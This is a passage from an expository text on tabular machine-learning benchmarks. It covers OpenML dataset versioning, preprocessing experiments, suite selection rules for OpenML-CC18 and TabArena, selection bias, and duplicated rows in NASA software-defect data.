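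Results from the wrong task type can still be useful. A regression model trained on zeros and ones might predict 0.7, which one can treat as a 70% probability. But its root-mean-square error cannot be compared with another paper's accuracy or log loss. Models that handle only classification, such as the tabular foundation model TabICL, would also be missing from the comparison. The 22 datasets make up about 7% of the collection, enough to matter for someone who sorts datasets by task type automatically.

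### Versions that share a name

Every OpenML dataset has a unique ID, but users can also refer to it by name and version number. When someone uploads a dataset under an existing name, OpenML gives it the next version number. Version 3 may therefore be a copy that someone else altered for one experiment rather than an improved version 2, and the two may have little in common except the name.

Erickson and colleagues found mismatched features and targets across 13 earlier benchmarks, which they partly blame on the version numbers. Some researchers had used copies made for other studies, for example with the target reduced to two classes. TabArena's curators searched for duplicates by name, ignoring versions, and then looked for the rawest form of each dataset they kept.

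For example, TALENT treats "elevators" as a regression problem, but TabZilla, a benchmark that McElfresh and colleagues published in 2023, uses a dataset of that name for classification. TALENT also includes two forms of "house_16H", both with 16 features. The regression form has 22,784 rows and the classification form has 13,488, so whoever converted the target seems to have also left out about 40% of the rows.

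The Seattle crime data in the Grinsztajn suite had changed even more. The suite uses a version called "seattlecrime6", whose target is an unexplained "Reported time". Tschalzev and colleagues found that this target differs greatly from the matching column in the raw data, and they conclude that the task no longer corresponds to a meaningful real-world problem. In their main text they blame OpenML's version numbers for the choice of this copy, but in the appendix they only suspect that this was the cause.

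Giving the ID makes clear which copy of a dataset a paper used. For example, TabArena lists its copy of German Credit as dataset 46918 and task 363626, so readers can retrieve the same rows, target and splits. They still have to find out whether and how the data was processed before upload, because OpenML does not distinguish raw from preprocessed datasets and descriptions rarely explain the difference.

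### Five datasets before and after simple changes

Tschalzev and colleagues tested how much preprocessing matters on three datasets from the Grinsztajn suite and two from TabZilla. They compared LightGBM and XGBoost with two neural networks: a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the standard simple design, and TabM, a newer network that trains many slightly different predictors together. For each train-test split, they tried 100 combinations of settings per model, or 20 on the very wide dataset "guillermo". They then made one simple change to each dataset, of the kind they would expect a practitioner to make after looking at the data, and compared the results.

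The table shows the average test scores before and after the change. Scores are R² (the share of the variation in the target that the predictions account for) for Seattle crime and New York taxi, and ROC AUC for the other three datasets.

| Dataset | Change | LightGBM | XGBoost | MLP | TabM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Treat dates as categories | 0.986 → 0.993 | 0.987 → 0.992 | 0.949 → 0.992 | 0.963 → 0.993 |
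| Seattle crime | Treat hours and minutes as categories | 0.186 → 0.185 | 0.186 → 0.186 | 0.180 → 0.185 | 0.181 → 0.186 |
| New York taxi | Add the time between start and end | 0.202 → 0.621 | 0.204 → 0.608 | 0.219 → 0.571 | 0.226 → 0.578 |
| Road safety | Add ratios of numerical features | 0.856 → 0.885 | 0.858 → 0.886 | 0.870 → 0.874 | 0.884 → 0.887 |
| Guillermo | Keep 200 of over 4,000 features | 0.915 → 0.915 | 0.914 → 0.916 | 0.836 → 0.911 | 0.901 → 0.920 |

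On the electricity data, trees seemed clearly better than neural networks until the dates were treated as categories, which shrank the gap between the best and worst models from 0.038 to 0.001. A tree can isolate one date with two cut-offs, "after Monday" and "before Wednesday", whereas a neural network tends to learn smooth curves, which give neighbouring dates similar predictions.

The taxi task is to predict the passenger's tip. The stored version had already split the start and end times into days, hours and minutes, so a model had to work out the length of the trip from several columns. This is awkward for trips such as a 20-minute ride from 23:50 to 00:10, where the hour and the minute both go down. Adding the duration as a feature roughly tripled R², and both tree models now beat the neural networks, which had been slightly ahead.

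Ratios helped the trees most on the road-safety data, where TabM's lead over XGBoost fell from 0.026 to 0.001. A tree compares one column at a time with a cut-off, so it needs many cuts to approximate a ratio. In the bank example, fitting the six training borrowers took two conditions, one on debt and one on income. If we divide debt by income, a single condition is enough for all ten borrowers, since everyone who repaid owed at most 0.375 of their income and everyone who didn't owed at least 0.379. (A program trained on the first six would probably put the cut-off a little too low and still get borrower 9 wrong.) The road-safety task is to predict the sex of a driver in an accident, which Tschalzev and colleagues consider ethically dubious and want benchmarks to drop.

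For guillermo, they kept the 200 features that a LightGBM model with default settings found most important. The MLP's score rose by 0.075, while the scores of the tree models, which cope better with irrelevant columns, hardly changed. TabM moved from third place to first, but its lead of 0.004 over XGBoost is small compared with the variation between splits, so the new order may be due to chance. On the Seattle data, the change made almost no difference to the tree models and little to the neural networks.

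The experiment supports the claim that better preprocessing often makes models more alike, although it made them less alike on the taxi data. Tschalzev and colleagues chose these five datasets because they had found something to improve in each, so the experiment does not show how often preprocessing matters.

### The same question on 51 datasets

*TabPrep* (Tschalzev, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how common such effects are. The program it describes adds features without anyone inspecting the data. It adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides numerical columns. It also replaces each category with the average target of other training rows in that category, and compares numbers with the average for their group, such as a borrower's debt with the average debt in the same occupation. It combines several columns into new categories, in case numbers such as postcodes act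 as labels.

Researchers added TabPrep, a step that adds features to the data, to a linear model, LightGBM, TabM and the tabular foundation model TabPFN-2.5, and tested them on all 51 TabArena datasets. They still tuned each model over 200 combinations of settings, but a quarter of these now included TabPrep, so tuning could reject the extra features where they did harm. On 24 datasets, at least one of the four beat the best previous result from 25 tuned models. A few of these wins must be luck, but if all 29 models were equally good, the four new ones would come first on only about seven datasets.

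TabPrep also changed the rankings. LightGBM and TabM, which had been well behind the foundation models, nearly caught up. TabPFN-2.5 with TabPrep overtook two newer models, TabPFN-2.6 and TabICLv2, so on this benchmark adding features helped more than using a newer model. TabPrep improved on the best previous score for 19 datasets, even when the previous results included those two models. On the 15 largest datasets, LightGBM and TabM did better than TabPFN-2.5 when all three used TabPrep.

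The extra features slow training, by a median factor of six for LightGBM. Two older programs for automatic feature engineering were much less practical. OpenFE took 19 times as long and ran out of time or memory on 22 datasets, while autofeat took 180 times as long and failed on 33. This helps explain why earlier benchmarks left out feature engineering.

### A recommended default task

Tschalzev and colleagues proposed in 2025 that OpenML attach a recommended task to each raw dataset. The task would have seven elements, most of which OpenML tasks currently lack or leave optional. The last column gives invented examples for the bank.

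| Element | In OpenML tasks now? | For the ten borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Yes | "Repaid?" |
| Preprocessing | No | Divide debt by income |
| Train-test splits | Yes | Train on 1 to 6, test on 7 to 10 |
| Validation for choosing settings | No | Cross-validate over three pairs |
| Default scoring rule | Optional | Accuracy |
| Post-processing of predictions | No | Turn probabilities above 50% into "yes" |
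| Score of a strong baseline | No, only uploaded runs | Accuracy of a well-tuned LightGBM |

Under the proposal, preprocessed copies would link to the raw dataset and list the steps that produced them, instead of being connected by name. Writing good defaults for more than 25,000 datasets would take far too long, so the work would start with those in an established suite, the AutoML Benchmark. Experts would review each task, approved tasks would get a "verified task" tag, and the wider community would keep the baseline scores up to date.

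However, a default may remove what some researchers want to study. Someone studying how models cope with irrelevant columns needs all of guillermo's features, not only the best 200. The choice of default also partly determines which model wins, because preprocessing can favour one model over another. Ratios favoured the trees on the road-safety data, and categorical dates favoured the neural networks on the electricity data.

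Experts may not agree on what the task is. Rubachev and colleagues classify the electricity dataset as leaky under a random split, because rows close together in time resemble each other. Tschalzev and colleagues think a random split can make sense if the aim is to fill gaps in a time series rather than to forecast. Setting a single default split would mean choosing one of these aims.

They answer that the default would be a reference, open to criticism and revision, and that researchers could still define their own tasks. OpenML already allows this. But they also say that researchers tend to use whatever a repository provides without examining it, and if so, many would treat the default the same way. Still, researchers already rely on defaults of a kind, such as the unexplained copy of the Seattle data, and a documented one would at least be easier to criticise. Repositories could reduce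 the risk by explaining each choice and showing alternative tasks next to the default. For preprocessing, they could also follow TabPrep and make the use of suggested features a setting to be tuned for each model.

TabArena has adopted parts of the proposal. On the advice of Tschalzev and colleagues, its maintainers run a strong reference system, AutoGluon, for four hours on every dataset. Anyone who contributes a dataset must answer 11 questions, including what preprocessing has already been done and who would benefit from better predictions, and must supply code that turns the raw source into a usable table. For a dataset on truck failures, the recommended steps are to join the original training and test files and convert the text "na" into missing values. These steps add no new features. The maintainers have left preprocessing tailored to each dataset and model for future work.

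## How benchmark suites are selected and what the rules exclude

With a benchmark suite, researchers don't have to choose their own datasets from thousands, but the suite's selection rules determine which kinds of problem their results cover. Some rules exclude faulty data, but many exclude data that is sound but slow or awkward to use.

### The rules of OpenML-CC18

OpenML's first suite was the OpenML100, a list of 100 classification tasks that Bischl, Casalicchio and colleagues (2017) proposed in *OpenML Benchmarking Suites and the OpenML100*. It restricted size and class balance but did not exclude artificial or very easy data, so it included three artificial puzzles known as the "monks problems". OpenML now recommends its successor, OpenML-CC18, because the older list contains time series and several datasets that are too easy for current algorithms.

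CC18 has 72 classification tasks. A later version of the same paper, *OpenML Benchmarking Suites* (Bischl, Casalicchio and colleagues, first posted in 2017), explains that the suite includes every verified and openly licensed dataset on OpenML up to mid-2018 that met a list of rules. The table lists the rules, the reasons given in the paper and OpenML's documentation, and typical problems that each rule removes.

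| Rule | Reason | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| 500 to 100,000 rows | Leaves enough test rows for cross-validation and keeps training times reasonable | Small clinical studies, large transaction logs |
| Fewer than 5,000 features, counted after giving each category its own column | Some algorithms become very slow or run out of memory | Gene-expression data, columns with thousands of postcodes |
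| At least two classes, each with 20 or more rows | Every class appears in every part of a ten-fold cross-validation; some software fails otherwise | Problems with a very rare diagnosis or fault |
| Smallest class more than 5% of the size of the largest | Always guessing the largest class would otherwise score well | Fraud, machine failure, screening for rare diseases |
| No sparse data | Many models cannot handle it well | Word counts and other tables made up mostly of zeros |
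| No time series or data streams | Standard software often ignores the order of rows | Demand forecasting, sensor readings |
| No grouped rows | All rows about one person would have to stay on the same side of the split | Repeated visits by the same patients |
| No artificial data | Its difficulty is hard to judge | Textbook puzzles |
| No subsets of larger datasets | There is no objective way to choose the subset | Convenient samples of big datasets |
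| Original target only | Changing the target is equally arbitrary | Prices cut into "high" and "low" |
| A source or reference | Researchers can look into odd results | Uploads of unknown origin |
| No perfect score from one feature, one cut-off or a decision tree | Methods would tie at 100% | Very easy problems |

According to OpenML's *Benchmark suites*, one aim was to choose datasets that many algorithms can use, and most of the limits on size and format serve that aim. They have little to do with how common or important a problem is. The limits help a researcher who wants to run a dozen methods overnight, but the suite contains nothing similar to the data of a shop with ten million sales.

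OpenML says its rule on class balance is probably the most debatable. At the limit it allows, one row in 21 belongs to the smaller class, so a model that always predicts the larger class is right 95% of the time. This is more a weakness of accuracy as a metric than of the data, since the same model has a ROC AUC of only 0.5. The rule would exclude loan data from a bank where 2% of borrowers default, which is not an unusual rate.

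Whether CC18's difficulty rule excludes a dataset depends partly on how somebody prepared the columns. A single cut-off on the ratio of debt to income was enough to classify the ten borrowers. If a larger dataset had the same pattern and the bank had stored that ratio as a column, CC18 would exclude it as too easy. If the bank had stored only debt and income, in separate columns, no single cut-off would work, and the dataset could stay in.

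The rule also treats methods differently, because it removes datasets that a decision tree solves perfectly but has no matching test for linear models. A dataset on which linear models score 100% may therefore remain in CC18. For example, a linear model can represent the condition "debt below 38% of income" exactly, while a tree can only approximate it. This probably biases the suite slightly against trees, though perfect scores are rare on real datasets.

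Bischl and colleagues admit that four of the 72 tasks break the suite's rules. "Sick" is another version of a thyroid dataset with several classes merged, "electricity" has features related to time, "balance_scale" is artificial, and MNIST needs a grouped split because each writer contributed many digits. They also summarise a study in which Cardoso and colleagues analysed 60 of the tasks to see which separate good classifiers from bad. Cardoso's team found both easy and hard tasks but did not consider the suite as a whole very challenging.

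### How other suites differ

Later suites borrowed many of these rules and changed others to suit their own purposes.

| Suite | Tasks | Rows | Time-ordered or grouped data | Another notable rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML Benchmark | 71 classification, 33 regression | At least 500 | Excluded, apart from airline data | Variety of subjects |
| CTR23 | 35 regression | 500 to 100,000 | Excluded | No ethical concerns |
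| Grinsztajn et al. | 45 of both kinds | At least 3,000 | Excluded | Linear models must do clearly worse |
| TabZilla | 176 classification, 36 in the final suite | No fixed limits | No general exclusion | The 36 are the hardest |
| TALENT | 300 of both kinds | At least 500 | No general exclusion | Timestamps removed |
| TabArena | 51 of both kinds | 500 to 250,000 for training | Excluded | A real predictive purpose |

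The AutoML Benchmark tests software that chooses and tunes models automatically. Gijsbers and colleagues drew its tasks from earlier papers, competitions and suites, including CC18 (*AMLB*, 2022). They dropped the upper limits on rows and features and the limit on class imbalance because they assumed such software should cope with harder conditions. They excluded columns of free text, which most of the tools could not use properly, but acknowledged that text is common in practice.

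They also tried to avoid giving any one subject too much weight. CC18 has six datasets about software defects, which make up 8% of its tasks, so a method that suits this kind of data ranks well six times on what is nearly one problem. Adopting all six would have carried the same bias into the AutoML Benchmark. The rule is sensible, but a program can't apply it, and Bischl and colleagues point out that nobody has published a step-by-step procedure for recreating the selection.

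CTR23 extends the approach of CC18 to regression. According to its page, *OpenML-CTR23* (Fischer, 2023), the target must have at least five different values. Simulated data are allowed, whereas the makers of CC18 removed them when in doubt. The difficulty test is very weak, since it removes a dataset only if a linear model fits all the rows perfectly, with an R² of exactly 1. The amount of testing depends on the size of the dataset, with ten rounds of ten-fold cross-validation for fewer than 1,000 rows, one round for 1,000 to 10,000 rows, and a single split with a third of the rows for testing above that.

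Grinsztajn and colleagues used a much stricter test of difficulty. They removed a dataset if a linear model with default settings came within about 5% of both a neural network and gradient-boosted trees. This makes sense for comparing trees with neural networks, because datasets on which all the models do equally well add little to the comparison. But as a result, the suite can't show how often a linear model would have been good enough, which many practitioners would want to know before adopting anything more complicated.

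TabZilla and TALENT relied more on collecting many datasets and less on judging each one. TALENT's selection of 300 datasets is the largest in the table. A large collection reduces the influence of any single bad dataset, but not the influence of a fault that many of its datasets share.

Researchers also change the suites when they use them. Bischl and colleagues list several papers that used the original AutoML Benchmark. One left out the four largest datasets to save computing time, while another used only four of the large ones because its method was meant for big data. Two papers can therefore name the same benchmark but share few or no datasets. Other papers added datasets from UCI and Kaggle, or replaced the suite's ten-fold cross-validation with a single split.

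### TabArena's selection

To build TabArena, Erickson and colleagues combined the dataset lists of 13 earlier studies, including CC18, PMLB and all the other suites in the table. The lists had just over 1,600 entries in total, with 1,053 different names. Two of the team then checked the datasets by hand against ten criteria.

| Criterion | What fails it | Names removed |
|---|---|---|
| Unique data and task | Copies, altered versions, near-identical tasks | 491 |
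| Data that belong to tables | Images (66), forecasting series (39), audio (13), text (12), control problems (5) | 135 |
| Real random distribution | Data from formulas or simulations | 74 |
| Real predictive purpose | Data collected only for scientific discovery | 49 |
| 500 to 250,000 training rows | Tiny datasets | 142 |
| Adequate quality | Unknown origin, or preprocessing that leaks the target and that nobody can undo | 32 |
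| Licence that permits academic use | Mostly Kaggle competition data | 9 |
| Independent rows (IID) | Time-ordered data (52), grouped rows (16) | 68 |
| Automatic download without an account | Data that no open repository can host | No separate count |
| No obvious ethical concerns | Boston Housing, for example | No separate count |

The curators selected 51 datasets. The published exclusion counts add up to 1,000, two fewer than the number of names removed. The curators removed nearly half of the names because they duplicated others, which the next section covers. Excluding those duplicates, they kept 51 of 562 distinct datasets, or 9%.

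TabArena's lower size limit applies to training rows. Because a third of the rows are held back for testing, a dataset needs about 750 rows in all, and the smallest one included has 748. No dataset failed only because it was too large. Another rule excluded trivial problems, on which some model always scores perfectly or several tie for first place, but every dataset that met the other criteria passed it.

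A program could have applied only the size limits and part of the search for duplicates. For the other criteria, someone had to find out where the data came from and what they were for, often by reading the paper that introduced them, so Erickson and colleagues think automatic selection currently produces more biased suites than careful manual work. The disadvantage of manual selection is that other people would make some decisions differently. For consistency, the curators excluded Higgs and MiniBooNE, two physics datasets that scientists simulated specifically as machine-learning problems. CTR23's rules would not have excluded them just for being simulated.

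### Whether the rejected datasets are defective

Few datasets from any of the earlier suites met all the criteria.

| Source | Datasets examined | Met TabArena's criteria | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenML-CC18 | 72 | 9 | 13% |
| TabZilla | 196 | 13 | 7% |
| TALENT | 300 | 39 | 13% |
| AutoML Benchmark | 104 | 15 | 14% |
| CTR23 | 35 | 8 | 23% |
| Grinsztajn et al. | 47 | 12 | 26% |
| TabReD | 8 | 0 | 0% |

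(The totals for TabZilla and Grinsztajn et al. are those in Erickson and colleagues' comparison. Elsewhere in the same paper they are 176 and 45, which would change the shares only slightly.)

Only 32 names failed on data quality, so the rejections don't show that around nine tenths of the datasets in common use are defective. When the curators removed duplicates, they could still keep one copy. A series of daily sales is a poor test of methods that assume independent rows, but it is a good test of forecasting. The 142 tiny datasets are too small for TabArena's protocol, but many people have to work with a few hundred rows, and Erickson and colleagues plan to include such data later.

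A low share in the table mostly reflects how much a suite's purpose differed from TabArena's. TabReD is the clearest example. It contains eight datasets from industrial applications and splits their rows by date, because it was built to test models on data that change over time. All eight therefore fail, by design, a requirement that random splits be fair.

On the other hand, 32 is a lower bound on the number of poor-quality datasets, because the curators stopped checking a dataset once it clearly failed one criterion. The table of reasons therefore records only the first failure they noticed. For example, the duplicates include 118 datasets generated from equations in Feynman's physics lectures and 62 generated from the Friedman functions, all of which would also have failed as artificial data. Nobody knows how many of the datasets excluded as images, as too small or as duplicates also have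 quality problems.

A dataset can also meet the criteria and still be poorly documented. TabArena includes German Credit among its 51 datasets and cites the original UCI deposit, which has a faulty code table. "Adequate quality" therefore means adequate for comparing predictive scores.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to CC18. Erickson and colleagues classify it as curated only by simple automatic filters, but Bischl and colleagues report inspecting and correcting its datasets by hand over several months. The low share of surviving datasets suggests different aims more than carelessness.

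### The curators' own methods

Nick Erickson and colleagues disclose that several of the people behind TabArena also develop methods it ranks. David Holzmüller co-authored RealMLP and TabICL. Lennart Purucker and Frank Hutter co-authored TabPFNv2, and Hutter is affiliated with PriorLabs, a company that develops tabular foundation models. Erickson, Purucker and Prateek Mutalik Desai develop AutoGluon, the system TabArena uses as its reference. Purucker led the selection of datasets with Andrej Tschalzev, who declares no such interest.

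These methods did well when TabArena appeared, with RealMLP leading the full leaderboard and TabPFNv2 ranking first on the datasets small enough for it. This could happen without bias, since people who build strong methods are also likely to build benchmarks. The curators also chose from other researchers' lists and published notes on each dataset. Anyone who doubts an exclusion can therefore check the reason given and challenge it, which is a better safeguard than most suites offer.

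The notes are less help with the choice of criteria, which probably matters more. Size limits can easily favour a model, even unintentionally, while removing a single dataset is unlikely to. TabArena's limits both help and hurt foundation models. Excluding datasets with more than 250,000 training rows or a time order helps them, because newer results show they are weaker on such data, but excluding tiny datasets hurts them, because they tend to be strong there.

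### Selecting datasets by their results

Some benchmark designers choose datasets after seeing how methods score on them. McElfresh and colleagues, for example, built TabZilla's final suite from the 36 datasets that were hardest in experiments they had already run. This focuses effort on datasets where the choice of method seems to matter, but it also makes differences between methods look larger than they are.

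Suppose methods A and B are equally good on each of 196 datasets. Their measured scores will still differ, because each score depends on which rows landed in the test set. If the gap between the scores is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, its average size over all 196 datasets will be about 0.016. Among the 36 datasets with the largest gaps in either direction, the smallest gap will be about 0.027 and the average about 0.036. A reader who saw only these 36 would wrongly conclude that the choice between A and B matters a good deal.

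In this case each method does better on about half of the selected datasets, so the selection exaggerates the differences between the methods without favouring either one. If A's inventor instead kept the 36 datasets on which A did best relative to B, A would appear to lead by 0.029 on average. Repeating the experiment with new test rows would reduce that lead to about zero.

In practice, methods usually do differ, and some of each gap is real. If the true gaps vary between datasets with a standard deviation of τ around zero, and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, then the real part of a measured gap is on average

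τ² / (τ² + σ²).

When both are 0.02, this is one half. The 36 largest gaps would then average about 0.051, of which about 0.025 would remain on new test rows. TabZilla's selection used many algorithms and repeated splits, which reduce the noise, so its gaps are probably less exaggerated than those in this example.

Curators can address this by choosing datasets using one set of splits and reporting scores from another, much like keeping validation and test rows separate. They can also choose datasets using methods that won't take part in the comparison. Neither approach removes every bias. A suite of problems that are hard for trees will still favour other methods on new test rows, because the difficulty doesn't depend on which rows were used for selection.

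Dropping failed runs is another form of selection by results, and it is easy to do without noticing. The AutoML tools in *AMLB* sometimes crashed or ran over their time limits, and the failures were related to the size and class imbalance of the data. If each tool's average covered only the datasets it completed, failing on hard datasets could improve that average. Gijsbers and colleagues fill the gaps with the score of a predictor that gives the same answer for every input. They acknowledge that this is a heavy penalty, which they chose partly to encourage developers to make their tools more reliable. TabArena applies a lighter penalty by using the score of a random forest with default settings.

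### How the choice of datasets changes the winner

A limit on dataset size alone can reverse the ranking of two models. Here are invented accuracies for a tabular foundation model and a gradient-boosted tree model on six datasets.

| Dataset | Rows | Foundation model | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 2,500 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
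| 5 | 40,000 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 200,000 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

CC18's limits would allow the first five datasets, and the foundation model would win by three to two. Grinsztajn and colleagues' suite, which requires at least 3,000 rows, would include only the last three, and the trees would win all of them. TabArena's size limits would allow all six, and the result would be a draw. Each result would be correct for its suite but a poor guide for someone whose data have a different size.

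Chance also affects which method comes out ahead, especially in small suites. Suppose method A is better than B on 60% of all the datasets that a suite could have included, and the curators pick at random. With 11 datasets, as in two of the 13 studies that TabArena drew on, B will win on more datasets than A about 25% of the time. With 51 datasets this falls to about 7%, and with 300 it is well below 0.1%. A larger suite therefore makes an unlucky draw less likely, but it doesn't correct for a rule that leaves out the datasets on which B does well.

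In *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), Dehghani, Tay and colleagues recalculated published rankings of language and vision models using different subsets of the tasks, and found that the leading model often depended on the subset. In a paper on over-optimism in benchmark studies, Nießl and colleagues (2022) reanalysed a comparison of methods for predicting patients' survival. They tried every combination of several defensible choices, including the datasets, the scoring rule and the treatment of failed runs, and the rankings varied widely. A researcher who tried many such combinations and published only one could make a mediocre method look good.

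TabArena provides a more recent measurement for tabular data. In its first round, Erickson and colleagues published separate leaderboards for the datasets that two of the foundation models could handle. A different model ranked first on each of three sets of datasets when models with tunable settings could combine several tuned configurations.

| Datasets | Number | Highest Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 training rows and 500 features | 33 | TabPFNv2 |
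| Classification, up to 100,000 training rows and 500 features | 36 | TabM |
| All | 51 | RealMLP |

TabPFNv2 ranked first on TabArena's 33 small datasets but seventh of 16 models on the full set of 51. Much of this drop occurred because TabPFNv2 could not run on the other 18 datasets, where the leaderboard gave it the default random forest's score. The full ranking therefore combines how well a model predicts with how many of the datasets it can run on. The tuned version of TabPFNv2 still had the best score on 11 of the 51 datasets, more than any other entry.

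The change at the top between RealMLP and TabM may be due to chance. On the full set they are 17 Elo points apart, and the uncertainty interval for each is wider than that. Erickson and colleagues also tested the differences in average rank. On all three sets of datasets, the leading models whose ranks did not differ significantly included at least one neural network and at least one gradient-boosted tree model. These results are too weak to show that TabM is the best model for classification, but there is better evidence that TabPFNv2 is strong on small datasets.

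The largest recent test of this kind, BeyondArena, comes from much the same team (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond IID*). It has 142 datasets and adds most of what TabArena left out: time-ordered and grouped rows, very large tables, and tables with very many features. *Beyond IID* reports that foundation models are excellent on tiny to medium-sized datasets with independent rows, but that gradient-boosted trees and conventional neural networks still do better on data that are not IID, or that are large or have many features.

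The winning models change quickly, but the pattern is harder to dismiss. Some of the evidence for it comes from developers of foundation models, who presumably would have preferred to see them win everywhere. Because of this pattern, a suite's rules on dataset size and time order largely determine whether a foundation model or an older method comes first. Someone choosing a model for 2,000 unrelated customers can reasonably follow TabArena's ranking. For forecasting next year's defaults from ten million loans, the results on large and time-ordered data are more relevant, even though they cover fewer datasets than the overall ranking.

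## Duplicated rows and duplicated datasets

Erickson and colleagues excluded datasets from TabArena most often for duplication, which causes different problems depending on whether rows or whole datasets are repeated. A repeated row matters when one copy is in the training set and another is in the test set, because a model can get the test row right by memorizing the answer. A dataset stored under two names or in two versions counts twice in any average over a suite. Different datasets from one source have a similar but weaker effect. If six datasets describe the same handwritten digits in different ways, a method that does well on one will often do well on the others.

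### Finding the copies

Each method for finding duplicates has its own blind spot.

| Method | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | Computes a short code from a file or row and looks for equal codes | Copies with any change, such as 52 stored as 52.3 |
| Fuzzy row matching | Rounds numbers, or accepts rows that agree in most columns | Copies with rescaled or recoded columns |
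| Perceptual hash | Shrinks each image to a coarse pattern and compares the patterns | Rotated, flipped or cropped copies |
| Embeddings | A trained network turns each item into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar items | Copies unlike anything in its training data |
| Tracing sources | Someone compares names, papers and documentation | Copies that nobody documented |

Hashing a whole file is of little use for finding duplicate tables, because sorting the rows or renaming a column changes the hash. Hashing each row works better, but it fails if one copy of a bank's data gives income in dollars and another in euros. Fuzzy matching can mistake different records for duplicates. If a table has only three coarse columns, two borrowers may well have the same values. The automatic reports that Romano and colleagues added to PMLB can't reveal that two datasets are copies, because each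 report covers only one dataset.

The results of perceptual hashing depend heavily on its settings. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, tried a common version that reduces each image to 64 bits and treats two images as copies if at most 5 bits differ. On a set of chest X-rays in which no test image was a copy of a training image, it flagged 93% of the test images, because all chest X-rays look alike at that resolution. They then compared the images at 64 by 64 pixels instead, which flagged none.

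Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, had more success with a finer hash for three-dimensional scans. It shrinks each scan to a 16 × 16 × 16 grid and records whether each of the 4,096 cells is brighter or darker than the median. Two scans count as copies if at most 100 cells differ, which is 2.4% of the bits, compared with 7.8% for the hash that failed on the X-rays. Of 1,000 flagged pairs checked by hand, 989 were real duplicates. The strict threshold has a cost, however. Among 4,000 pairs that the hash did not flag, 974 were duplicates too, many of them different reconstructions of the same scan. (Each pair consisted of a scan and its closest match, so randomly chosen pairs would contain far fewer.)

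Embeddings can link images that are not copies of each other. Li, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Duplication Auditing in National-Scale Neuroimaging Repositories*, looked for people who appear under more than one identifier in 95,129 brain scans. This can happen when a study issues new identifiers to protect privacy, or when someone takes part in several studies. An exact hash found 1,316 groups of identical scans. A trained network then suggested further matches, and human reviewers accepted 1,275 groups of records as each belonging to one person. The procedure recovered all 54 pairs that genetic data had already confirmed, which is good evidence that it misses few matches, though 54 is a small sample.

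Tracing sources is slow but finds duplicates that the other methods can't. For TabArena, a program could compare only the datasets' names, ignoring case, hyphens and underscores. People had to find identical data under different names, alternative versions of a dataset, and separate datasets for the same task.

### Repeated rows in the NASA data

NASA's software-defect data show how common repeated rows can be. Each row describes one program module with measures such as its number of lines, and the target is whether the module had a defect. More than a quarter of 208 defect-prediction studies published up to 2010 used these data. The six software-defect tasks in OpenML-CC18 also come from them. The table gives counts from *Data Quality* (Shepperd, Song and colleagues, 2012) for the copies in PROMISE, a software-engineering repository.

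| Dataset | Rows | Rows identical to another row | Rows with the same features as another but a different class |
|---|---|---|---|
| JM1 | 10,885 | 2,628 (24%) | 889 |
| KC1 | 2,109 | 1,070 (51%) | 253 |
| KC2 | 522 | 182 (35%) | 118 |
| PC1 | 1,109 | 240 (22%) | 13 |
| PC3 | 1,563 | 189 (12%) | 9 |
| PC4 | 1,458 | 166 (11%) | 3 |

CC18 uses ten-fold cross-validation, so each copy of a test row has about a 90% chance of being in the training data. On KC1, at least 46% of test rows therefore have an exact copy in training, label included. A method that classifies 80% of new rows correctly could score about 89% by memorizing those copies. The 89% is an upper limit, because many of the repeated modules are probably short, simple functions that the method would have classified correctly anyway.

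Researchers disagree about whether to remove such rows. Gray, Bowes and colleagues (2011), in *The misuse of the NASA metrics data program data sets*, warned that repeated rows could make much of the training and test data identical. Their cleaning, which also dealt with other faults, removed 6% to 90% of the recorded values, depending on the dataset. Shepperd and colleagues argue that the decision should depend on the study's purpose. Two different modules can have the same measurements, and someone predicting defects in one program will keep meeting modules like ones seen before, so removing the repeated rows would make the test harder than the real task. They see a better case for removal in a study of how well a method carries over to other programs.

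CC18's users mostly want to know which method is better in general, so the second purpose seems closer to theirs. Distinguishing repeats that are separate modules from accidental copies would help, but it requires an identifier for each module. Repositories could keep the identifiers in a column for checking and mark that column as excluded from model inputs.

Some duplicate rows arise because a repository has dropped columns. NASA's version of PC1 has 43 columns and 85 identical rows, whereas the PROMISE version has 22 columns and 240 identical rows. Modules that differed only in the dropped columns probably became indistinguishable.

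The order of cleaning steps can change which rows remain. Suppose three borrowers have the same income, debt and years in work, and two repaid while one did not. If a program first deletes contradictory pairs, it removes one borrower who repaid and the one who didn't, and the third stays with no sign of a contradiction. If it first reduces the two identical rows to one, it then deletes both remaining rows as contradictory. Shepperd and colleagues chose the second order. They also point out that deleting contradictory rows can make results look too good, since real data contain such cases.

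There is some evidence that cleaning changes conclusions. Petrić, Bowes and colleagues (2016), in *The Jinx on the NASA Software Defect Data Sets*, compare two earlier studies. Lessmann and colleagues found no significant difference between the top 17 methods on the original data, but Ghotra and colleagues found significant differences in a similar comparison on cleaned data. The cleaning removed impossible values as well as repeated rows, so the change can't be attributed to duplicates alone. *An empirical study of public data quality problems* (2018) comes closer to isolating the effect of duplicates, because it removed only identical and contradictory rows from the Jureczko datasets, another popular set of defect data. It reports very different performance on most of them.

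Cleaned versions of the NASA data have been public for more than a decade. When the site hosting them closed, Shepperd moved them to a new one as *NASA MDP Software Defects Data Sets* (2018). Yet the major benchmarks seem to use the uncleaned files. Chapman's description of JM1 on OpenML gives PROMISE as the source. The row counts of JM1 in TabArena and of five NASA datasets in TALENT also match those of the uncleaned PROMISE versions. TabArena's published criteria include a search for duplicate datasets but no check for repeated rows.

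The cleaned files may not be much better. Petrić and colleagues found that 99.6% of the rows in the cleaned JM1 break a simple rule about line counts that holds in all ten of the other datasets they checked. When they removed the rows of PC4 that broke a second rule, no defective modules were left. Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* that researchers still published about 1,585 such experiments between 2019 and 2023, though not all used NASA data.

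### One dataset under several names

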